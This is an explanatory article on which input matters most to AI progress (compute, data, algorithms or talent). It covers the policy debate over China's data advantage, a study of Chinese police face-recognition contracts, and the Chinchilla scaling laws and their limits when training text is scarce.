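# The relative importance of data, compute, talent and algorithms in AI progress

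## The four inputs and what it means for one to matter most

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on four inputs: computing power (compute), data, algorithms, and talent, meaning the researchers and engineers who use the other three. People have long argued about which matters most. The answer is important to companies deciding what to buy next and to governments that want to know what they could keep from a rival. In the late 2010s many commentators expected data to matter most and to give China an advantage. Since October 2022 the United States has focused on compute instead, restricting sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. People who disagree about the inputs are often answering different questions, which are easier to tell apart once it is clear where each input enters the making of a model.

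### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The model gains its knowledge by training on an enormous amount of text. During training, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's average error on text it has never seen is called its loss, and is a common measure of progress.

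Developers use the inputs at different stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. They first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and try to balance topics and languages, which can take a great deal of human labour. Pretraining, the first round of prediction, then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and needs vast amounts of data and compute. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The report describes this stage as needing only moderate compute but a great deal of labour. The finished model uses compute every time it answers a question, and "reasoning" models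 use more because they write out intermediate steps first.

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes* (Villalobos and Ho, 2022) equates a trillion English tokens with about 750 billion words. The usual measure of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.

Algorithms are harder to count. The term covers the whole method for building a model, including the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the order of the training stages. The standard example of an algorithmic improvement is the transformer, a network design from 2017 that underlies most leading models today. It let developers build a more capable model with the same chips and text.

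### The AI triad and its extensions

Much policy writing starts from the three inputs listed in Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Buchanan summed up the technology in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." As Buchanan acknowledged, computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and the paper's contribution was to present the division to policymakers.

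Its main illustration is GPT-3, the text generator that the American company OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to around 540 gigabytes. They devised a model with about 175 billion adjustable parameters and ran it on high-performance computers for days. Buchanan attributes the breakthrough to the combination of data, model and computers. The thirteen-word definition doesn't mention people, although engineers do nearly everything in Buchanan's account of GPT-3.

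Later writers filled that gap in different ways. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) keep the triad as the technical inputs and treat human capital as something all three require. They point out that the inventors of the transformer had roughly the same data and compute as earlier researchers, so the advance came from people. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) lists data, computing power, talent and institutions. He does not list algorithms separately. He includes institutions because his subject is national power, which depends on how well a country works AI into its economy and armed forces.

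Regulators need a different list of inputs. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) adds "humans and organizations" to the triad on the ground that an AI system cannot bear legal liability, so the law must assign it to someone who can. It also adds energy, partly because data centres are running short of it and partly because governments already control the permits for power plants and grids.

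Some recent work still uses the original triad despite these amendments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the drivers of past progress, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) applies the three headings to countries that want to build their own AI industries. The triad plus talent is the most useful list for explaining how models get better. Energy contributes to a model by powering the chips, so it can count as part of compute. Institutions, in Scharre's sense, mostly affect how a country uses the AI it has.

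### Four questions in one

"Which input matters most?" can mean at least four things. It can be about share, which is how much of past progress came from each input, or about marginal return, which is how much a little more of one input would add today with the others held fixed. Someone worried about a slowdown is usually asking about the binding input, the one that the others cannot make up for when it is scarce. A government thinking about a rival is asking about leverage, its power to slow that rival by withholding an input.

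The answers can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory in a small country has spent five years on a model that transcribes speech in a minority language. The model's score on a 100-point test has risen from 20 to 60, and the laboratory wants to reach 90.

| Input | Points gained so far | Points that 10% more would add now | Highest possible score with today's supply, if the other inputs were unlimited | Source of supply |
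|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 20 | 0.5 | 85 | Published papers |
| Compute | 11 | 1 | 80 | Chips from one foreign country |
| Data | 6 | 0 | 65 | Recordings made at home |
| Talent | 3 | 2 | 90 | The local university |

Algorithms account for the largest share of the progress, half of the 40 points gained. Talent has the highest marginal return, because chips are idle for lack of engineers to run experiments on them. But data is the binding input, because the recordings contain too few rare words and dialects for any model trained on them to score above 65, however many engineers the laboratory hires. A hostile government would target compute, the only input it could cut off.

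The ranking by marginal return can also change, while the account of past gains stays the same. Once the score reaches 65, another engineer adds nothing and new recordings become the best purchase, but this doesn't alter what produced the first 40 points. That history is therefore not proof of what the laboratory should buy next.

Researchers can estimate each of these in the real industry, but all the methods need care. Economists have defined marginal return most precisely. They express it as an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1% and the rest stay fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a shortcut to estimate it from company accounts. A developer that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research.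 At that point, each input's price is proportional to what one more unit of it would add. Price times quantity, divided by total spending, is the input's share of the budget, and what one more unit would add times quantity, divided by total research effort, is its elasticity. The two are equal if doubling every input doubles research effort, as the derivation assumes. So if compute takes 60% of a research budget, 1% more compute should raise research effort by about 0.6%.

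Developers' budgets are at least partly visible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. But spending is not a reliable guide to an input's importance when a developer cannot buy what it wants. A company shut out of the chip market may spend very little on chips when it would gain most from having more.

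Whether an input can limit progress depends on how well other inputs can substitute for it. If clever engineers can fully make up for missing chips, a chip shortage only makes progress more expensive. If they can't, the shortage caps progress. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, compute for experiments, compute for training and high-quality data as possible bottlenecks, without singling one out. An input's value as leverage depends less on the technical facts than on who controls the supply, and Scharre singles out chip supply chains as a source of leverage. In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who went on to work in the Biden administration, recalled that a conviction that computing power was important preceded the work on the 2022 export controls.

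One way to estimate each input's share of past progress is to ask AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked them how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. The gaps were modest and individual answers varied widely. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misread the question. It is easy to misread because respondents had to imagine half the research effort with algorithms improving just as before, even though algorithms come from research effort.

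### Why the inputs are hard to separate

The same difficulty affects more careful measurements. Compute and data tend to rise together, because developers with more chips usually train larger models on larger datasets. When a bigger training run produces a better model, an analyst can't tell from that run alone how much of the gain the extra text would have brought by itself. When inputs multiply each other, the credit each one gets even depends on the order in which the analyst counts them. For example, ten times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient together produce a thirtyfold gain, and whichever the analyst adds last will seem to have contributed more.

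Data and algorithms are hard to separate for a different reason. Cunningham and colleagues follow common practice in defining algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer removes millions of junk web pages from its training data and its next model reaches the old level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled by this definition, even though the training code is the same. The developer may well have found the junk with a new filter, and it isn't obvious whether a filter is an algorithm or part of the data.

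Developing an algorithm takes compute before the algorithm saves any, because researchers find out which ideas work by training models and comparing the results. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run producing a named model follows a long series of experiments, tests and unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. AI companies use some of the remaining compute to generate synthetic text as training data for later models. A country that loses access to chips therefore stands to lose some future algorithms and data as well, and a breakdown of past training runs would not show that loss.

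### How fast compute and data have grown

Training compute is the best-documented input. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold each year since 2020. It has doubled every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues gave the same yearly rate in February. However, a single rate fitted to six years could hide a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that figures for models since 2024 are scarce.

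Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, by Epoch AI's figures, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown about 1.5 times a year. Multiplying those rates gives a little over 5 times a year. Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This can't continue for long, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends frontier models will reach that length around 2027. Unless developers then add chips faster, growth in training compute will slow.

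Estimates for data are lower and agree less. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training datasets grow 2.5 times a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3.7 times for language models. The rate depends heavily on which models are compared. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3 has a dataset of about 370 billion units of text, and Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, has 36 trillion. That is nearly a hundredfold rise in five years, or about 2.5 times a year. Using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of Qwen3 gives a rate above 3, because it came out only a few months later and is listed at 150 trillion.

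In both estimates, data grows more slowly than compute. This is expected, because the compute needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text, so developers can spend extra compute on either. With five times the compute, developers can double the size of the model if they use 2.5 times the text, but can make it only about a third larger if they use 3.7 times the text.

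## Why data was expected to decide, and where it did

### The case for data

The best-known argument for data came from Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist in China who had previously run Google's business there. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Lee wrote that a successful AI system takes computing power, technical talent and data, but that past a certain threshold talent brings diminishing returns and "data makes all the difference". He argued that an average engineer with far more data can then beat the world's leading experts.

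Lee's reasoning depended on how mature he judged AI to be. *What China Can Teach the U.S. About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a New York Times essay adapted from his book, divides a technology's life into an age of discovery, when scientists make the breakthroughs, and an age of implementation, when companies turn them into products. Lee thought AI had entered the second. In remarks that Stanford Engineering reported, he said the last big breakthrough, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), was about nine years old and reasonably well understood, so young engineers were enough for most applications.

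China seemed to have an advantage in data. It had more than 800 million internet users, well over twice the population of the United States (Chandler, 2018, *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*). Lee put more weight on how much companies knew about each user, because people in China used phone apps to buy groceries, book doctors and pay for electricity. In 2019 he said that they made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans and ordered 10 times as much takeout (quoted in Fortune, 2021). He also expected the advantage to grow. In a McKinsey interview, *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence* (2018), he described a loop in which a company that launches early collects data sooner and uses it to improve its algorithm. By 2020 the importance of data was conventional wisdom among American defence experts, according to Ryseff's *The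 United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*.

Three engineers at Google had made a similar case a decade earlier in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They looked at speech recognition and machine translation and concluded that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" with less data. The translation programs of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and they had overtaken programs built on elaborate rules of grammar. Google had also collected a trillion words from web pages. The text was full of misspellings and broken sentences, but it was a million times larger than the carefully annotated collection that earlier researchers had used, and the engineers thought its size outweighed the errors.

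Their most striking example is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the gap with pixels from other photographs. The same algorithm that worked poorly with thousands of photographs worked well with millions.

These arguments suited supervised learning, in which a model learns one task from examples labeled with the right answer. A bank's fraud detector, for instance, learns from past payments that investigators have marked as honest or fraudulent. It can only learn patterns that appear in those examples, and because most kinds of fraud are rare, the examples must include many payments to cover enough cases of each. A payment company collects such examples in the course of doing business. Its competitors can read the same research papers and hire similar engineers, but they don't have access to its records.

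Halevy and his colleagues advised developers to use unlabelled material that people had already produced for their own purposes, because labelling by experts is slow and expensive. Much of that material is on the public web, where a developer in any country can collect it. Their article is therefore good evidence that data matters, but rather weak evidence that it favours China.

### What a logarithmic return is worth

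Neither argument quantified the value of more data. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) did so for images. The standard public dataset, ImageNet, had stayed at about a million labelled images for five years while chips became more powerful and models grew larger. Google had an internal collection of 300 million images, which an algorithm had sorted into 18,291 categories using signals from the web. About a fifth of the labels were wrong.

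The researchers trained the same kind of network on 10 million, 30 million, 100 million and all 300 million images. They then adapted each network to other tasks, such as finding and naming the objects in a photograph. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of points.

On one object-finding test, scored from 0 to 100, the network scored 31.9 after training on 30 million images and 36.8 after training on 300 million, a gain of 4.9 points from ten times the data. On a logarithmic curve with that slope, a country with *r* times its rival's data would lead by 4.9 × log₁₀(*r*) points. Four times the data would give a lead of about 3 points. Even Lee's fiftyfold ratio for mobile payments would give a lead of only about 8 points, if the same curve held for payments.

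A three-point advantage can decide which of two products people buy, but maintaining it takes more new data as datasets grow. Going from 100 million images to 400 million brings the same 3 points as going from 10 million to 40 million, but takes ten times as many new images. This evidence suggests that data has diminishing returns, as Lee rightly said of talent.

Some of those 4.9 points also came from extra compute. Every network made four passes over its images, so the run with 300 million images used ten times as much computation as the run with 30 million. Sun and colleagues also tested the largest run partway through. It scored 35.0 after 1.3 passes and 36.8 after four, so roughly tripling the computation on the same images added 1.8 points. On the logarithmic curve, tripling both images and computation adds about 2.3. This comparison is rough, because a run designed to stop early would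 probably have scored better than one interrupted midway. Still, it suggests that extra images alone added much less than the curve implies.

Larger networks also gained more from the data. Switching from ImageNet to the 300 million images raised the object-finding score by about 3 points for a network with 152 layers, but by less than 2 for one with 50. In an earlier experiment with 100 million Flickr photographs, performance had levelled off, and Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because its networks were too small. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of work on very large image collections, likewise reports that model size seemed to be the bottleneck.

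Evidence also suggests that the experiment understated the value of data. It used training methods tuned on a million images, and there was no time to find better settings for 300 million because the largest run already took two months on 50 chips. Google later enlarged the collection to nearly 3 billion images, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that this gave a better model even without a larger network or longer training.

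### Police cameras and face recognition

The best evidence that data helped Chinese companies comes from face recognition. Developers need video of the same faces from many angles, and in China the police have more of it than anyone. Companies can get access to that video by winning a police contract. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

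Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this access led to more products for ordinary customers. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and matched them to a database of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. To measure output, they counted the new software and major upgrades each firm registered with the government. They then sorted the software by intended customer, using a text classifier trained on 13,000 hand-labelled products.

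The economists compared only firms that had won police contracts. A police contract also brings money, prestige and political connections, so comparing firms with and without one would not have isolated the effect of data. For 387 of the firms, the first contract came from a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) with more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and for the other 532 it came from a prefecture below the median. The economists compared how much each group's output changed after the contract.

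Firms with contracts in camera-rich prefectures released about 1.0 more commercial products than the others after one year and 1.9 more after three years. The three-year difference equals 20.2% of their output before the contract. Its standard error is 0.55, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. These firms also released 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9%. Any diversion of engineers from commercial projects to police work was too small to cancel the benefit.

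Before the contract, firms in camera-rich prefectures were older, had more capital and had released more software than firms in the other group. However, their output had not been growing faster, and the result hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for these differences. They also allowed for the size of the contract and the wealth of the prefecture. Political connections could also have explained the effect, but it remained when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and again when they left out firms working in their home province. It also appeared among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, and which therefore had less reputation to gain.

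This is strong evidence for a fairly modest claim. The economists could not see what data each firm received, so they used camera density as a stand-in. They counted products but did not test whether the products recognised faces more accurately. Their classifier identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. Firms with contracts in camera-poor prefectures also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years. The extra 1.9 in camera-rich prefectures is therefore about a quarter of the total rise there, although even a camera-poor contract brings some data.

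The study estimates a marginal return, the effect of more police video on firms that already had police contracts. It compares only Chinese firms, so it does not estimate how much of China's success in face recognition came from data. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* nevertheless described the research as finding that authoritarian states may have an inherent and decisive advantage in the field. The published study concludes only that government data contributed to the firms' rise, and it leaves open whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI generally.

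### Why a national total means little

Many specialists rejected the idea of a national data advantage at the time. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, responded to Lee's figures with "Don't buy into that hype", according to Fortune. The analyst Matt Sheehan replied more fully in *Much Ado About Data* (2019), written for the think tank MacroPolo. Sheehan compared data to labour, whose value to an economy depends on skills and mobility as well as headcount, and rated the two countries on five dimensions.

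| Dimension | Who was ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Mixed | Chinese apps grew faster at home, but WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook 2.3 billion |
| Depth | China | Phone apps recorded far more of a person's offline life |
| Quality | United States | Records were more accurate, and more of them were in consistent digital form |
| Diversity | United States | American companies had users of many nationalities and languages |
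| Access | China | Cities and police shared data from public cameras with companies |

Sheehan admitted that these ratings were fairly subjective, but they show why a lead in one dimension may help little with a particular product. A system trained on a billion Chinese faces will be excellent in China but may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. The economist Preston McAfee used the same point to criticize Lee's account of the Chinese market. If that market is so unusual that only local companies can succeed in it, McAfee wrote in *Review of AI Superpowers*, its data will be nearly useless for services elsewhere. McAfee also doubted China's advantage in payments data, since Visa handles transactions on a scale similar to WeChat Pay.

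The Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Messier than Oil* (2020). It found that comparing countries' total data is misleading, and that the advantage in any application goes to the first country to have suitable data cleaned, labelled and ready for training. China's government may be able to obtain more commercial data than the American government, but little of it is useful for combat. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the analysis, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn nothing about crossing a shelled landscape from civilian cars' traffic data.

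The face-recognition study is consistent with this objection. Police video helped firms make commercial products because shop and police camera systems do almost the same task, matching faces across video. The result does not imply that the video would help anyone build a translator.

### When data is the binding input

Data is most likely to hold back progress when a task needs examples that nobody produces in everyday life, or that only one organisation holds, and there is no good substitute. In Beraja and colleagues' economic model, government data adds nothing if firms can easily replace it with private data. Firms working on face recognition could not do this because they had no source of street video comparable to the government's.

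More data helps only if the other inputs are good enough to use it. A small network gains little from another 100 million images, and a larger one needs more compute. The method also has to be known. Lee conceded that the United States would have the advantage in driverless cars if the main obstacle was finding a better algorithm, and China would have it if the main obstacle was implementation. Road data is still scarce enough to matter. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Miller (2026) expected the detailed pictures of American streets that autonomous-driving companies are collecting to enable new driving abilities. Companies have to gather these pictures street by street, and China's larger population does not make American streets easier to record.

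The value of more data also depends on how much a developer already has. Hays and Efros needed millions of photographs before their program worked at all, and a developer with only thousands would have gained more from new photographs than from almost anything else. Once a dataset is large enough for the program to work, the gains from adding data follow the logarithmic curve, and the money may be better spent on another input.

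Language models avoided the shortage of labels because they learn by predicting ordinary text, much of which any developer could download. China's records of payments and takeout orders gave it no obvious advantage in building them. Some programs don't need human data at all. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Sheehan pointed out in 2019 that if such methods spread, data would lose value relative to advanced chips and research talent.

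## How scaling laws trade data against compute

Language models can train on unlabeled text, but developers still have to choose how to divide their compute between a larger model and more text. Since 2020 they have based that choice on scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss of a large training run from the results of many small ones. These formulas also give a rough estimate of how much extra compute would make up for having less data, and vice versa.

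### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The researchers, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

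L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because the next word in a text is rarely certain. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model too small to represent every pattern in language, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

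The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those exponents, increasing the parameters tenfold divides the model-size penalty by 2.2, and increasing the text tenfold divides the data penalty by 1.9. Loss is on a logarithmic scale, so a rise of only 0.1 makes perplexity about 10% higher.

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, a rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To make a prediction, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token.

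With compute fixed, doubling the number of parameters means halving the training text. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters (N) would reduce it as much as 1% more text (D), which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the large models that followed had well over 100 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

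Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be roughly 3.2 times as large. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for every run and took losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. Those losses were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

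DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with a similar amount of compute to its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On another collection of 62 tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute to produce an answer, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

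The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mix of sources. The two models were also the only pair that DeepMind could compare at that size. Still, the improvement is large, and it required neither more chips nor a new kind of network, because developers had been using too little text for the compute they had.

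### A tenfold cut in data or in compute

The formula can also be used to estimate whether Chinchilla would have been worse if its developers had had only a tenth of the text or only a tenth of the compute.

The answer depends on the constants, and the published ones were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions, and that the fitting program had stopped too early because of a mistake in how it scaled the errors. The 2022 constants implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with the ratio they used for Chinchilla. The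 refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

In the first case, the developers have 140 billion tokens and spend the same compute on a model with 700 billion parameters. In the second, they have a tenth of the compute and keep 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 22 billion parameters and 443 billion tokens. The formula then predicts these losses:

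| Constants | Chinchilla's loss | Part due to limited text | Rise with a tenth of the text | Rise with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.94 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.92 | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.096 |
| 2024 refit | 1.97 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.080 |

With the printed constants, the two cuts raise the loss equally. With the refit, the data cut raises it only about two thirds as much as the compute cut. All three sets of constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but they divide it differently among its causes. The refit attributes about half as much of the loss to limited text and more to the irreducible floor. Even rounding one exponent changes the effect of the data cut by almost a fifth. Any ranking of data against compute based on these constants is therefore likely to be fragile.

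The refit is more trustworthy because it fits the recovered data better and agrees with the other two methods. However, it probably understates how much this data cut would hurt performance. A model with 700 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens has only 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were far higher than the formula predicted, in some cases 70% above those of models with similar compute.

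Extra compute is a good substitute for text when the shortage is mild, a poor one when it is severe, and eventually no substitute at all. With the refit, a developer who has half of Chinchilla's text can reach the same loss with a model 2.4 times as large, which takes 22% more compute. A quarter of the text takes 3.7 times the compute, and a fifth takes nearly ten times. With less than about a seventh, no model is large enough, because the data penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's data and model-size penalties combined. With the unrounded 2022 constants, half the text takes 90% more compute, and the limit is about a fifth.

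### Training on the same text again

These calculations assume that the model sees each token once, but a developer who is short of text can repeat it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested this with about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass over 178 billion tokens.

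To describe the declining value of repetition, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For small R, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. After about 16 passes the gains fade quickly, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the original text. In the same experiments, adding computer code to scarce text could double the effective amount of data, even for tests of ordinary language alone.

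The formula is seriously flawed because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. They then trained the models that each formula recommended. With 500 million unique tokens, the original Chinchilla formula recommended eight passes at one compute budget and ten at twice that budget. Doubling the compute made the result worse, raising perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44. Their own formula recommended larger models and fewer passes, and doubling the compute lowered perplexity from 18.48 to 17.73.

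*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated data by comparing each training run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300.

Developers with only a tenth of Chinchilla's training data could repeat it instead of building a giant model. They would keep Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and train on their 140 billion tokens ten times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that is equivalent to 1.1 trillion fresh tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. By Chai and Xiong's measurements, ten passes is well beyond the point where a repeated token loses half its value, so the total would be below 770 billion, perhaps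 far below. Both estimates extrapolate from much smaller models, especially the second, which comes from models of at most 361 million parameters.

### Unlimited compute and fixed text

Chai and Xiong also found that a fixed supply of text limits how much compute is worth using. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula predicted the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data. It predicted a higher loss for any larger amount of compute, however the developer divided it between model size and passes.

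That limit depends on the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model could get with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard methods the same problem appeared, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned this way, performance kept improving as models got larger.

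Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Kim and colleagues estimated that the best combination, with unlimited compute, would match what the standard method could do with 5.17 times as much text. That figure is an extrapolation, but averaging five trained models with 1.4 billion parameters each achieved a factor of 3.75. The researchers also trained a single small model on text generated by eight models together. It kept 83% of the benefit of averaging and took an eighth of the compute to run.

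The extra compute goes into training. Those five models together have 700 times as many parameters as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter allows for 200 million tokens. The gain also seems to be one-time. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the factor of 5.17 to stay roughly constant with more. That factor equals between one and two years of growth in training datasets at recent rates.

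Compute can therefore replace more text than the Chinchilla formula implies, but only if researchers find methods that use the extra compute effectively. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) similarly criticizes Lovelace and colleagues' advice for assuming the same training settings at every model size. The point at which data becomes the limiting input depends partly on algorithms.

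### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of the supply of text. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each. Allowing for uncertainty in every step, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive that most open training datasets draw on, holds about 130 trillion.

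The researchers judged that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly can increase the effective supply up to fivefold. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the effective supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If datasets keep growing as they have, developers will be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

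The original forecast was that high-quality text would run out in 2024, based on a supply of only about 10 trillion tokens. The supply estimate rose because researchers had learned to filter web pages well enough to make better training data than hand-picked collections, and had found that training on the same text more than once works. The usable supply therefore depends on how well developers can filter and reuse text.

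More recent figures vary for the same reason. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives more than 100 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, in line with the earlier estimate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and write that training datasets are approaching this limit. Developers are not limited to that amount, since Qwen3's dataset already had 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

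Progress would continue for a while after developers ran out of new text. Epoch AI calculated that if datasets stayed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute normally would, which is about three years of compute growth at the recent rate. After that the gains would level off. Private messages and closed social networks contain much more text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and would seriously violate people's privacy. They considered text generated by AI models more promising.

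### What the formula leaves out

The Chinchilla formula counts every token as equal, whether it comes from a textbook or a spam page. Its constants apply to one mixture of text, and a better mixture would change them. Besiroglu and colleagues mention research in which higher-quality text lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter. Developers already take quality into account. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating the best web text several times and leaving out large pools of medium-quality text, which the formula would count as a loss of data.

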